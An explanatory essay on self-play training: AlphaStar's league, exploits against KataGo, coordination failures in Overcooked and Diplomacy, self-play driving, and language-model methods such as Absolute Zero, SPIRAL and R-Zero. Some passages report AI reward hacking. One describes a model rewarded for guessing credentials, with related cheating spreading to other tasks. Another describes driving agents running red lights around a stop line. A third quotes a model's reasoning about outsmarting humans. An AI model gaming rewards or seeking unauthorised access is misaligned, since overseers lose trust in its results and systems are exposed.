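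A main agent chose a past opponent with probability proportional to (1 − w)^p, where w was its win rate against that opponent and p set how strongly to favor difficult ones. Suppose the agent beats 99 opponents 95% of the time and one exploiter only 20% of the time. Under fictitious play, it would meet the exploiter in 1% of games, so those losses would have little effect. With p = 2, the 99 opponents have a combined weight of 99 × 0.05² = 0.25, and the exploiter has a weight of 0.8² = 0.64. The agent then plays 72% of these games against the exploiter until it learns to win them.

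AlphaStar reached a higher rating than 99.8% of ranked players. The main exploiters also became less successful over time, which suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left to find. In smaller experiments, agents trained with plain self-play reached a high rating but forgot more about how to beat earlier versions of themselves.

The league needed a lot of computing power. It trained 12 agents for 44 days on 32 of Google's AI processors each, or about 17,000 processor-days, and nine of the 12 agents existed only to improve the other three. When *TStarBot-X* (2020) tried to reproduce the method, a single training period for the exploiters took more than ten days. AlphaStar also needed to start from human games, and DeepMind thought it had almost no chance of finding good strategies without them.

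It is also unclear how exploitable the final agents were. They played people anonymously online, so opponents couldn't study them over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these tests "do not directly measure" how AlphaStar would hold up under repeated play. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. A more direct test would be to freeze the final agents and train a new agent to beat them, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

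Other methods aim more directly at an equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimization tracks how much better each alternative action would have done and shifts play toward the better ones. Programs using it have beaten professional poker players, but it is hard to apply to very large games. DeepMind's DeepNash used a different method to approximate an equilibrium in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and far more possible games than Go. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both suggest trying such methods as defenses against attacks like theirs, but neither group tried them.

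### Strong on average, weak in places

KataGo could beat any professional in an ordinary game even while it was losing to the ring attack, so Sutskever could still be right that self-play can lead to very high ability. But the attacks show that a very strong program can still fail in simple ways, so we can't infer from its win rate that it is reliable.

A copy of an agent usually shares its blind spots, which is a problem for the idea that competition teaches an agent whatever it needs to learn. The attackers in Go found KataGo's faults by training only to beat it. The exploiters in AlphaStar's league also trained to expose other agents' faults rather than to be good all-round players. Competition can therefore be a good way to find weaknesses, as Sutskever suggested in 2025 when he spoke of models that check one another's work. But someone has to set up and pay for that search, and it may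 still miss some weaknesses.

A person who lost a large ring to this trick would probably watch for it in the next game. KataGo's network stays fixed while it plays, so it can lose the same way repeatedly. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the program while its opponents are still learning to beat it, so that they would at least have to keep finding new tricks.

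## Does self-play work without an opponent, a simulator or a clear winner?

Self-play can work without opposed sides or a clear winner, but engineers have usually had to add human data, hand-written rewards or more varied training to get results that were useful to people. Nobody has used it on a large scale without a simulator. In Dota 2, the two teams had opposite goals, and the game program determined which had won. The same program served as the simulator, so OpenAI Five trained in the game it later played against OG. Most useful work, by contrast, involves helping people in a world that no program reproduces exactly, and often nobody can say for certain who did it best.

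### Two copies that drive on the left

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver has to move to one side. If both move to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass safely and each scores 1. Otherwise, they crash and each scores −1.

An agent learns this game by playing with copies of itself, and at first it chooses at random. By chance, left works slightly better in the early games, so the agent starts to choose it 60% of the time. Its copies do the same. Choosing left now scores an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2, and choosing right scores −0.2. Training makes left more common, which raises its average score further, until all the copies drive on the left and score 1 every time.

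The agent then meets a person who drives on the right. They crash every time, so the agent scores −1. Before training, when it chose at random, it would have averaged 0 with the same person. Self-play has taught it to coordinate perfectly with its copies but made it worse at coordinating with this person, and the problem doesn't show up in its training scores.

Driving on the left and driving on the right are both Nash equilibria, since a driver who switches alone will crash. Self-play would settle on one of them by chance, so two separate training runs would agree only half the time, and drivers from runs that disagreed would crash. If a task involved ten independent conventions of this kind, two runs would agree on all of them about once in 1,024 attempts. In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter which equilibrium strategy an agent learns, because they all guarantee the same minimum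 result against any opponent.

An opponent's mistake in Go usually helps the agent, even if the agent didn't expect it, but when players share a goal, a partner's mistake hurts both of them. An agent that has practiced only with skilled copies of itself may not know how to recover.

### Cooking with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both cooks earn 20 points for each delivery.

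The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They used half of the games from each kitchen to train a network to imitate people, then trained a PPO agent with that network as its partner. They trained a second imitator on the other half and used it in place of people during tests. They compared the PPO agent with one trained by self-play and one trained with a population of other agents.

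The self-play agents did extremely well with copies of themselves. They did much worse with the simulated person, and struggled to match even a network that only imitated people. They had picked up rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, for example, the self-play agent used only the top one. If its partner filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it usually played as if everyone would move in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

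Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played with one type of agent. The agent that had practiced with a model of people scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens, and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. The researchers guess that real people worked out the self-play agent's habits and adapted to them, which the simulated person couldn't do.

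The experiment may exaggerate the problem because each agent trained in a single kitchen, where rigid habits work well. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that self-play might do better if one agent had to learn many kitchens, since it would then need more general ways to coordinate. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) supports this with an agent that trained in varied kitchens with a varied population of self-play partners. When 73 people played with this agent and five alternatives in two of the original kitchens, it coordinated with them better than the alternatives did, so the lack of variety in training explains part of self-play's apparent failure.

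### Human teammates in Dota

OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself, but people could play alongside it. OpenAI considered showing this at The International in 2018 but decided against it because it assumed the program would need special training. When OpenAI later tried mixed teams, it was very surprised by how well they worked. The Dota host Sheever said that one of the program's heroes "gave his life for me at some point". According to WIN.gg, 18,689 people took part in the Arena's cooperative mode.

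Carroll and colleagues doubt that this shows much about coordination, because a strong player can help a team win without adapting to anyone. To separate coordination from individual skill, OpenAI could have compared the program's heroes with human teammates of equal skill. It reported only that testers felt supported, learned from the program and had fun.

There are also reasons to expect Dota to be easier than Overcooked in this respect. OpenAI Five's heroes had almost no way to signal one another, so they had little chance to develop a private code. In the card game Hanabi, by contrast, agents that trained together learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was safe to play, which no person would guess. OpenAI also trained its heroes in random teams under varied conditions, much as the 2026 Overcooked agent trained in varied kitchens. Finally, a hero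 under attack needs the same kind of help whether a person or a program controls it.

### Diplomacy and six-player poker

Diplomacy is a harder test because players have to cooperate with some of their rivals. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 wins. All units are equally strong, so an attacking unit often needs support from another unit, which can belong to a different player. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game's design prevents anyone from winning without help. Researchers often use the "no-press" version, in which players can't talk and have to show their intentions through their moves.

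Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, describe DORA, which learned by self-play without human games or a shaped reward. They first trained it on a popular two-player version, France against Austria. In 26 games against top human players, it averaged 87% of the available score, or 78% after a correction for luck. Like KataGo, DORA was superhuman but had serious weaknesses, and an opponent trained specifically to beat it won about 90% of their games.

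The researchers then trained DORA on the full seven-player game. They tested it in games that pitted one copy of a program against six copies of another. If the two programs were equally good, the single copy would average a seventh of the score, or 14.3%.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
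| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| A program that started from human games and then used self-play | SearchBot | 36.3% |

DORA dominated when its copies were in the majority, but was slightly below average among human-like players. It did even worse with a version of itself that had started from a different random seed. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that each run had settled into its own equilibrium, incompatible with the others. In Diplomacy, an order to support an attack has to match the attack exactly. If one program always attacks with the northern unit and supports with the southern one, and its ally does the opposite, both orders fail.

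The last row shows that self-play can still be very useful if the program starts by imitating people. After self-play, that program was much stronger than SearchBot. But the researchers got its best version by keeping it close to human play. They never updated the part that suggested moves, and they stopped training early.

Later Diplomacy programs used a more systematic way of staying close to people, which *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes. Engineers train one network to imitate human moves, then have the player maximize

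expected reward − λ × difference from the imitating network

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method is ordinary self-play when λ is zero and imitation when λ is very large. Earlier work had found that a moderate penalty could produce a program that predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation and played much better.

In the road game, even a tiny penalty would be enough to lead self-play to the human convention instead of a random one. If the penalty makes the untrained agent choose right 51% of the time, right earns 0.02 on average and left earns −0.02, so self-play reinforces choosing right. Diplomacy has many more conventions, and breaking some of them may bring an immediate gain, so an initial bias toward them might not last.

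Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, including conversation, and ranked in the top 10% of human players. The podcast No Priors credits it with building trust, forming alliances and passing as human. Noam Brown, who helped to build DORA and Cicero and later joined OpenAI, says in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025) that he first treated Diplomacy like poker, expecting that an unexploitable strategy would win in practice. It didn't, so the team switched to modeling the other players and responding to them. He compares this to joining a table where everyone speaks French, where you should switch to French even if your English is excellent.

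Brown's earlier work shows that self-play can still succeed without a theoretical guarantee. He and Tuomas Sandholm built Pluribus, a program that used self-play to reach a superhuman level in six-player poker, where the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games doesn't apply. Pluribus probably succeeded because poker players have little use for cooperation. The rules forbid partnerships, and no bet depends on another player making a matching move. The lack of a guarantee is therefore a poor guide to whether self-play will fail. A better guide is how much an agent's success depends on other players sharing its conventions.

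### Driving in a simulator

Apple's success with simulated driving is some of the best evidence for self-play outside games, because driving depends heavily on shared conventions. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator called Gigaflow, in which up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians share a small town. One network controls all of them and learns with PPO, using no recordings of human driving.

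A full Gigaflow training run covers 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. That is about 1,000 years of experience a day, four times as much as OpenAI Five got from a far larger system. The researchers estimate a cost of under $5 per million kilometers, or less than $8,000 for the whole run.

The researchers tested the trained network on three standard driving benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without training it on any of them. It beat the best previous system on each, although each of those systems had been built for that one benchmark. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. Most of the others happened because the benchmark started the car in a collision or another vehicle swerved into it.

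Gigaflow's most impressive figure comes from its own simulator, where the cars averaged over 3 million kilometers between incidents. For reference, the paper mentions that American drivers average about 829,000 kilometers per crash reported to the police. But all the other cars in that test were copies of the same network with its settings adjusted to put safety first, so the test mostly shows how well the copies drive with one another. The benchmarks offer more independent evidence, but they have no live drivers either. Simple rules control the other vehicles, sometimes along paths that real drivers once took.

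Gigaflow also gets human driving conventions, such as which side of the road to use, from the map and the reward function, so it doesn't have to discover them. The network receives the position of each lane, and its reward includes a bonus for staying centered and aligned in one. Other parts of the reward penalize collisions, running red lights and hard braking.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) shows what can happen to conventions that the reward leaves out. The researchers, at the University of Tartu in Estonia, followed Gigaflow's approach with a map of their own city. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, were trained on much less experience, and scored around 30 out of 100 on a CARLA test where Gigaflow scored 93.

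Sisask and colleagues then set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road, which was supposed to give way. The cars never collided, but the main-road car gave way 59% of the time. When the researchers hid the line telling the side-road car to yield, only one of the 63 outcomes changed. The copies had found a way to share the junction safely that had almost nothing to do with the traffic rules. A human driver who expected the other car to follow those rules could be in danger.

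A little human data can help a lot here too. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a simple reward of 1 point for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They added a penalty for departing from a network that imitated people, as in Diplomacy, and varied how much human driving that network had learned from. In the tests, all other road users replayed recorded human journeys.

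| Method | Human driving used | Collisions that were the agent's fault |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with a penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% |
| Self-play with a penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with a penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% |
| Self-play with a penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% |
| Imitation, refined in simulation | 52 days | 1.6% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut these collisions by two-thirds, and 30 hours brought no clear further reduction. The penalty also made the car leave the road more often, in 1.4% of tests with 30 minutes of data compared with 0.6% without any. Recorded drivers can't react, so the test doesn't show how people would respond to the car. Still, in contrast to imitation, self-play supplied most of the driving skill, and the human data mainly influenced which of many workable styles the agent learned.

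### Is the world too big to simulate?

None of these agents had driven a real car. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they worked entirely in simulation and mostly left out perception. Their network receives a list of nearby vehicles with positions and speeds, which a real car has to work out from cameras and other sensors.

Richard Sutton objects that the world is far more complex than any simulator. His objection would apply even to a much better simulator, because an agent that learns only in simulation will keep meeting things that the simulator's designers left out.

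The Tartu project had this problem even when moving from one simulator to another. Cars in CARLA respond to steering and acceleration in a more complicated way than the ones in training, and at first the networks made no meaningful progress because they steered too much or too little. The researchers varied the strength of the controls by up to 10% in either direction during training, without giving the network this information, which was crucial to getting it to drive in CARLA at all. OpenAI had used the same idea to move its robot hand from simulation to reality.

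The best reply to Sutton is that a simulator doesn't have to match the world if training covers a range of possible worlds that includes one close enough to the real one. This approach works for things the engineers know they are uncertain about, such as friction, but helps less with things nobody thought to include.

Companies and researchers are now trying to close the remaining gap in driving. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses self-play to train systems that drive from images, and reports that their skill carries over to real-world observations after lightly adapting the part that handles vision. PlusAI (2026), a self-driving truck developer, says self-play lets its system rehearse difficult encounters millions of times. A separate safety layer checks several possible paths for collisions before the truck takes one, so the truck doesn't simply follow the learned policy.

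Driving is also relatively easy to simulate. Engineers understand how cars move and have detailed maps, and most encounters last only seconds. A simulator for teaching or negotiation would mainly have to simulate people, including what they know, what they want and how they react to advice. The obvious source for that is records of human behavior, so self-play would still depend on human data, but through the simulator instead of the training examples.

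### Tasks without a score

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether to change jobs. No rule determines which answer wins. The results may take years to appear and depend on much besides the advice, and the person can't take both jobs to compare them. Research reports are also hard to judge, because readers may weigh accuracy, coverage and clarity differently. Having two copies of the system compete to give the best answer doesn't help unless something can judge which answer is better.

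Driving falls between Dota and these tasks, and experts already disagree about how to score it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another car, while nuPlan's scoring leaves out red lights and rewards progress. A driver could therefore improve its nuPlan score by running a red light.

Sisask and colleagues could tell by watching whether a car had yielded properly, but they couldn't find a general formula for it. Their red-light penalty, which applied when a car crossed the stop line during a red light, looked easier to define. But the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars learned to run the light by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. The researchers watched 110 red-light violations and found this in about 16% of them.

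In place of a built-in score, engineers can write a detailed reward by hand, as OpenAI did for Dota, measure some effect in the world, ask people which of two results is better, or have a second model judge. Each of these measures only part of what people want, so training may produce a model that scores well without doing what they intended.

Brown thinks people make too much of this difficulty. He gave Latent Space the example of Deep Research, an OpenAI product that searches the web and writes reports. He said it does very well even though nobody has an exact measure of the best possible report, because people can tell a good report from a mediocre one and that is enough to guide improvement. This is a good argument against the view that AI can improve only where a computer can check the answers. But it depends on people being able to judge the result, which gets harder when reports cover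 things readers don't know. It also doesn't show that competition between copies of an AI would help.

Brown is more doubtful about self-play itself. He does hope that many AI systems cooperating and competing over a long time could build up knowledge as human civilization has, which is close to Sutskever's idea of a society of agents. But when the interviewers asked what objective should replace winning, he said only that many people were thinking about it.

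He also warned against simply inventing a contest. Suppose one model sets mathematics problems, another tries to solve them, and the first wins whenever the second fails. The first could win by asking for the product of two 30-digit numbers, which is hard for a language model. This contest meets all three conditions that Dota met, because it has two opposed sides and a computer can check every answer immediately. But the models could spend their training on long multiplication, and getting better at that isn't the kind of progress anyone wants.

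## Has self-play become a core method for training language models?

Self-play is not a core method for making language models more capable, as far as AI companies have disclosed. The leading models of 2026 learn from an enormous amount of human text, then from people's preferences and, through reinforcement learning, from tasks that a computer can score. Researchers have shown that small language models can also improve by setting themselves problems or playing games against copies of themselves, though the gains often stop early. The largest disclosed use of self-play is at OpenAI, which uses it for the narrower purpose of making its models harder to trick.

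### How companies train the leading models

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens. The text came from sources such as public web pages, partner organizations, ChatGPT users, and professionals who created examples of their work. Some of it was synthetic text written by older models such as GPT-5.6.

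A language model starts from text that people have already written. Reading 10 trillion tokens of it at 250 words a minute, without a break, would take about 57,000 years. OpenAI Five had a similar amount of experience, 45,000 years of Dota, but it had to generate all of that by playing.

Developers use people's preferences to train language models after pretraining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, mentions crowd workers who help with "preference selection", which usually means choosing the better of two answers. Engineers can train a model on such choices with the method Sutskever showed at MIT in 2018, which used a person's clicks to train a simulated leg to do a backflip.

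Reinforcement learning also teaches the models to reason. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it trains them to write a long chain of thought before they answer, to try different strategies and to recognize their mistakes. Researchers usually use verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check of the answer, such as a unit test for a program or a proof checker for a proof. *LongZero* (2026) calls this the standard recipe for reasoning.

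*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, credits the company's work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The role of pretraining fits what Sutskever said in 2018 about how far bigger language models would go.

The training sections of the two system cards do not name a reinforcement learning algorithm or say how much computing went into each stage. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Mythos 5 as undisclosed. OpenAI does say that specialized internal models generate some of its training examples for reasoning and coding. Outsiders can't tell whether it also rewards those models for writing examples that other models learn from. If it does, it is already doing something close to published self-play methods.

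### Why learning from checked answers is not self-play

Suppose a model tries a math problem eight times, and a program finds two of the answers correct. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its score minus this average, which is 0.75 for a correct attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. Training makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely and the reasoning in the wrong ones less likely.

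Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now common in language model research, is a descendant of PPO, the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five. It keeps PPO's limit on how far one update can move the model, but replaces PPO's learned estimate of expected reward with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. OpenAI had also used PPO itself to train the forerunners of ChatGPT on human preferences. PPO provided a dependable way to learn from trial and error without ruining the model. It doesn't need an opponent, and OpenAI had already used it without one to train a robot hand.

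Learning from checked answers shares an important feature with self-play. The model produces its own attempts, so more computing power means more training data. But the problems don't get harder as the model improves. Once it solves a problem in all eight attempts, every attempt has an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing more from that problem. The same is true of a problem it never solves. OpenAI Five's opponents improved whenever it did, but here somebody has to keep finding problems of the right difficulty.

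Automatic checks can also reward the wrong thing. Anthropic found that some computer-use tasks in Mythos 5.1's training had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials, and that related cheating spread to tasks the model had not trained on. The company removed the faulty tasks from later training runs.

### A model that writes its own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people may soon be unable to write enough good problems for reasoning models, and that human problems might teach little to a model smarter than humans. In the paper's method, a single language model writes the problems as a "proposer" and attempts them as a "solver".

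All the tasks are about short Python programs, so a computer can find the right answer by running the program. Take a program that returns the second-largest number in a list. Given the list 4, 9, 2, it returns 4. Hiding the result, the list or the program produces three kinds of task:

- **Deduction:** The solver sees the program and the list and has to predict the result.
- **Abduction:** The solver sees the program and the result, 4, and has to find a list that produces it. Any list that works is correct.
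- **Induction:** The solver sees several lists with their results, plus a short description, and has to write the program. Python then tests it on lists the solver has not seen.

For deduction and abduction, a round of training goes like this:

1. The software shows the proposer a few earlier tasks and asks for something different. The proposer writes a program and an input.
2. Python runs the program twice. The software rejects it if it crashes, gives two different results or uses certain packages that could do damage.
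3. The solver attempts the task several times, and Python checks the answers. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs 0.5, and a badly formatted one costs 1.
4. The software works out the proposer's reward from the solver's success rate.
5. Training adjusts the model using the rewards from both roles. The new task joins the stock of earlier tasks.

The stock began with a single program that just returned its input.

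The proposer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed, or 0 when s is 0 or 1. With two successes in eight attempts, s is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75. *PhysEvolve* (2026) applies the same approach to physics problems. It uses a different formula, 4a(1 − a), to decide which kinds of task to set more often, where a is the solver's recent accuracy on that kind.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | 1 − s, with zero at both ends | 4a(1 − a) |
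|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as favoring tasks of moderate difficulty, but the formula pays the most for a task that the solver barely manages once. The description is still roughly right on average, because the proposer can't control exactly how many attempts succeed. If each of eight attempts has a chance p of success, the average reward is

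(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

The subtracted term is the chance that all eight attempts fail, in which case the proposer gets no reward. The proposer's average reward is 0.29 for a task with a 5% chance of success and 0.50 for one with a 50% chance. It peaks at 0.65 when the chance is about 26%.

This reward avoids the crudest form of Noam Brown's multiplication contest, because numbers too long for the solver to multiply earn nothing. But shorter numbers that the solver multiplies correctly a quarter of the time would keep earning close to the maximum, because the formula measures only whether a task is hard enough, not whether the skill is useful.

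Two methods try to supply the missing direction. *INFUSER* (2026) rewards the proposer when training on its questions improves the solver's accuracy on a chosen set of target problems. *CompassPlay* (2026) compares the change that a new task would make to the network with the change that correct solutions to 32 math problems would make, and rewards the proposer if the two changes point in the same direction. Both methods direct practice toward a target, but people have to choose that target.

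### What did the proposer add?

Zhao and colleagues trained several small open models this way. In their best-known result, a 7-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family improved from an average of 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and math tests. The best comparable model trained on human-made problems scored 48.6.

That model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, had started from the general version of Qwen, however. Among models that started from the general version, human problems still had a slight edge:

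| Training of the general 7-billion-parameter model | Human-made problems | Coding | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Proposer and solver | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Solver only | 0 | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| Proposer and solver, without showing earlier tasks | 0 | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 8,500 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

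Coming this close without any human-made problems is impressive, but the proposer's reward contributed little. In the solver-only experiment, the model still wrote its own tasks, but training never rewarded it for writing good ones, and it achieved 5.6 of the 7 points of improvement anyway. Showing the proposer its earlier tasks mattered more, probably because it made the new ones more varied.

The math gains stand out because all the practice was on code. Zhao and colleagues report that math scores rose 10.9 points for the general model and 15.2 for the code model, compared with an average of 0.65 for six models trained on human-made coding problems. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because four of the six started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen that already scored 37.0 in math. The other two started from the same code model as Absolute Zero and gained 3.6 and 4.6 points,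 so the transfer from code to math is still about three times as large with self-made tasks.

Among the code models, bigger ones benefited more. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points overall and the 14-billion-parameter one gained 13.2. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3.2, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-made problems. The Llama model also produced a passage of reasoning about how to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One strange passage is weak evidence of what a model will do, but Zhao and colleagues take it as a reason for people to keep watching the process, even though they no longer have to write the problems.

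### Language models that play games against themselves

A proposer and a solver are only partly opponents, since the proposer gets no reward if the solver always fails. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is much closer to OpenAI Five. It had copies of one language model play zero-sum games against each other and rewarded only the final result. The games were tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move.

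The researchers then tested the models on eight sets of academic questions, mostly in math. For comparison, they trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Starting model | Before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
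| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Sutskever had hoped for this kind of transfer in 2018, but OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents showed very little of it. Here, training on very simple games improved scores in mathematics.

Liu and colleagues also kept the training method the same and changed the opponent, a comparison missing from the Dota work. Training against an opponent that moved at random made the model collapse. Against a fixed version of Google's Gemini, the model's win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than in self-play and then leveled off, apparently because it had learned to exploit that one opponent. In self-play, the model won 51% to 52% of games against a slightly older version of itself throughout training, and its reasoning scores kept rising for longer. This is good evidence that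 an evenly matched opponent helps.

Self-play also required a correction for differences between the players' roles. In tic-tac-toe, the player who moves first has an advantage, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good reasoning. The researchers therefore compared each result with the model's average in the same role. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only its moves, and its average on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

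### Does self-play teach anything new?

A model's score can rise because it has learned something new or because it has become more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, it has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises the 5% to 50% is very useful, but the model could already solve the problem sometimes. Zhao and colleagues scored one answer per question, so their averages can't distinguish new abilities from improved reliability.

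The SPIRAL results suggest that much of the improvement was of this kind. The models with large gains were mostly base models, which had little training beyond pretraining. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had already learned to reason at length, gained 1.4.

The game results also suggest that conventional training can bring a model to almost the same level as self-play. Against a stronger version of Gemini, the 4-billion-parameter base model won an average of 18.7% of its matches across six games. Self-play on three of those games raised this to 59.5%, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6%.

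Tic-tac-toe and poker contain no number theory, so the models must have learned whatever number theory they knew during pretraining. Liu and colleagues think the games taught habits of reasoning. Late in training, the model worked through a problem case by case in 72% of the games they examined and 71% of the math solutions. It calculated expected values, which is essential in poker, in 78% of games but only 28% of math solutions. Another model classified the reasoning, so the exact percentages may be imprecise, but the explanation is plausible.

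Training that brings out a model's hidden ability may still produce new abilities if it continues long enough. Once a model reliably solves problems it used to solve only by luck, it can attempt harder ones that were previously out of reach, and training can then reinforce its occasional lucky successes on those. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, so some combination of pretraining and reinforcement learning can go beyond answers people already knew. OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra trained on problems written by a model.

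### How much human data does "zero data" involve?

Many of these papers have "zero data" in their titles. The phrase means that people supplied no questions or answers during the final stage of training. All the models had already learned from human text in pretraining.

AlphaGo Zero and OpenAI Five started with random parameters. A language model that started this way could not learn through Absolute Zero, because its proposer would write random characters instead of valid Python. The solver would then have nothing to solve, and neither role would ever earn a reward.

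How much a model gains also depends on the text it was trained on earlier. Before proposer-and-solver training, the code version of Qwen scored 23.9 points in math, against 27.5 for the general version. Afterwards it was slightly ahead, with 39.1 against 38.4. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a strong background in code makes this kind of training more effective. Their results support the claim that it can replace many human-written problems, but are not evidence that it can replace human text.

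### When the copies agree on a wrong answer

Running Python code shows what a program returns, but most questions in ordinary language have answers that no program can establish. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a challenger model writes reasoning problems, a solver model answers each one many times, and the solver's most common answer counts as correct. The challenger gets a higher reward for problems at the edge of the solver's ability, where the solver's answers disagree.

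Self-play training worked surprisingly well at first on the Qwen3 base models. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.5 points in math and 7.5 in general reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 3.8 points in general reasoning after three rounds.

The majority answer can be wrong. Suppose a question has one tempting wrong answer, and the solver answers it nine times. If each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 73% of the time. At 50%, it is right half the time. At 40%, it is right only 27% of the time, so training usually pushes the model further toward its mistake. The challenger is rewarded for questions that divide the solver's attempts, so the majority answers become less reliable as the challenger improves.

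Real solvers do somewhat better than this example, because their wrong answers often differ from one another. It is worse when a solver makes the same mistake consistently, because all its attempts agree and the mistake goes unnoticed. KataGo had a similar weakness involving large rings of stones, which self-play did not expose.

### Why the gains run out

*R-Diverse* (2026) notes that this kind of training often makes quick early progress that it can't sustain, and may then collapse. The paper attributes this to a lack of variety that is easy to miss. Developers usually check that the problems within a batch differ from one another, but the next batch can still contain similar problems. They also compare wording, so a question about two trains and a question about two boats count as different even if the same equation solves both.

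*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found the same thing when it tracked the problems that R-Zero's challenger wrote. Their real variety stopped growing early, around when the solver's progress is known to level off, but standard measures of wording showed nothing unusual. The timing doesn't prove that the lack of variety caused the plateau, but it is what one would expect if the solver was practicing the same few skills.

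OpenAI faced the same lack of variety with the monster Roshan in Dota and addressed it by changing the game at random. Absolute Zero shows the proposer its earlier tasks for a similar reason, and the average score was 3 points lower without this step.

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) gives a more general explanation. Early methods had a model write many solutions and then trained it on the correct ones. They stopped working once the model had exhausted what it could already produce. The position paper argues that self-play will stall in the same way unless each round of self-made data contains something new that the model can learn.

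Larger models seem to take longer to plateau. On coding tasks similar to their training tasks, Zhao and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model leveled off, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions were still improving after 200 updates. But 200 updates is a short run compared with that of Rerun, OpenAI's second Dota system, which improved for almost two months.

### Debate, verifiers and judges

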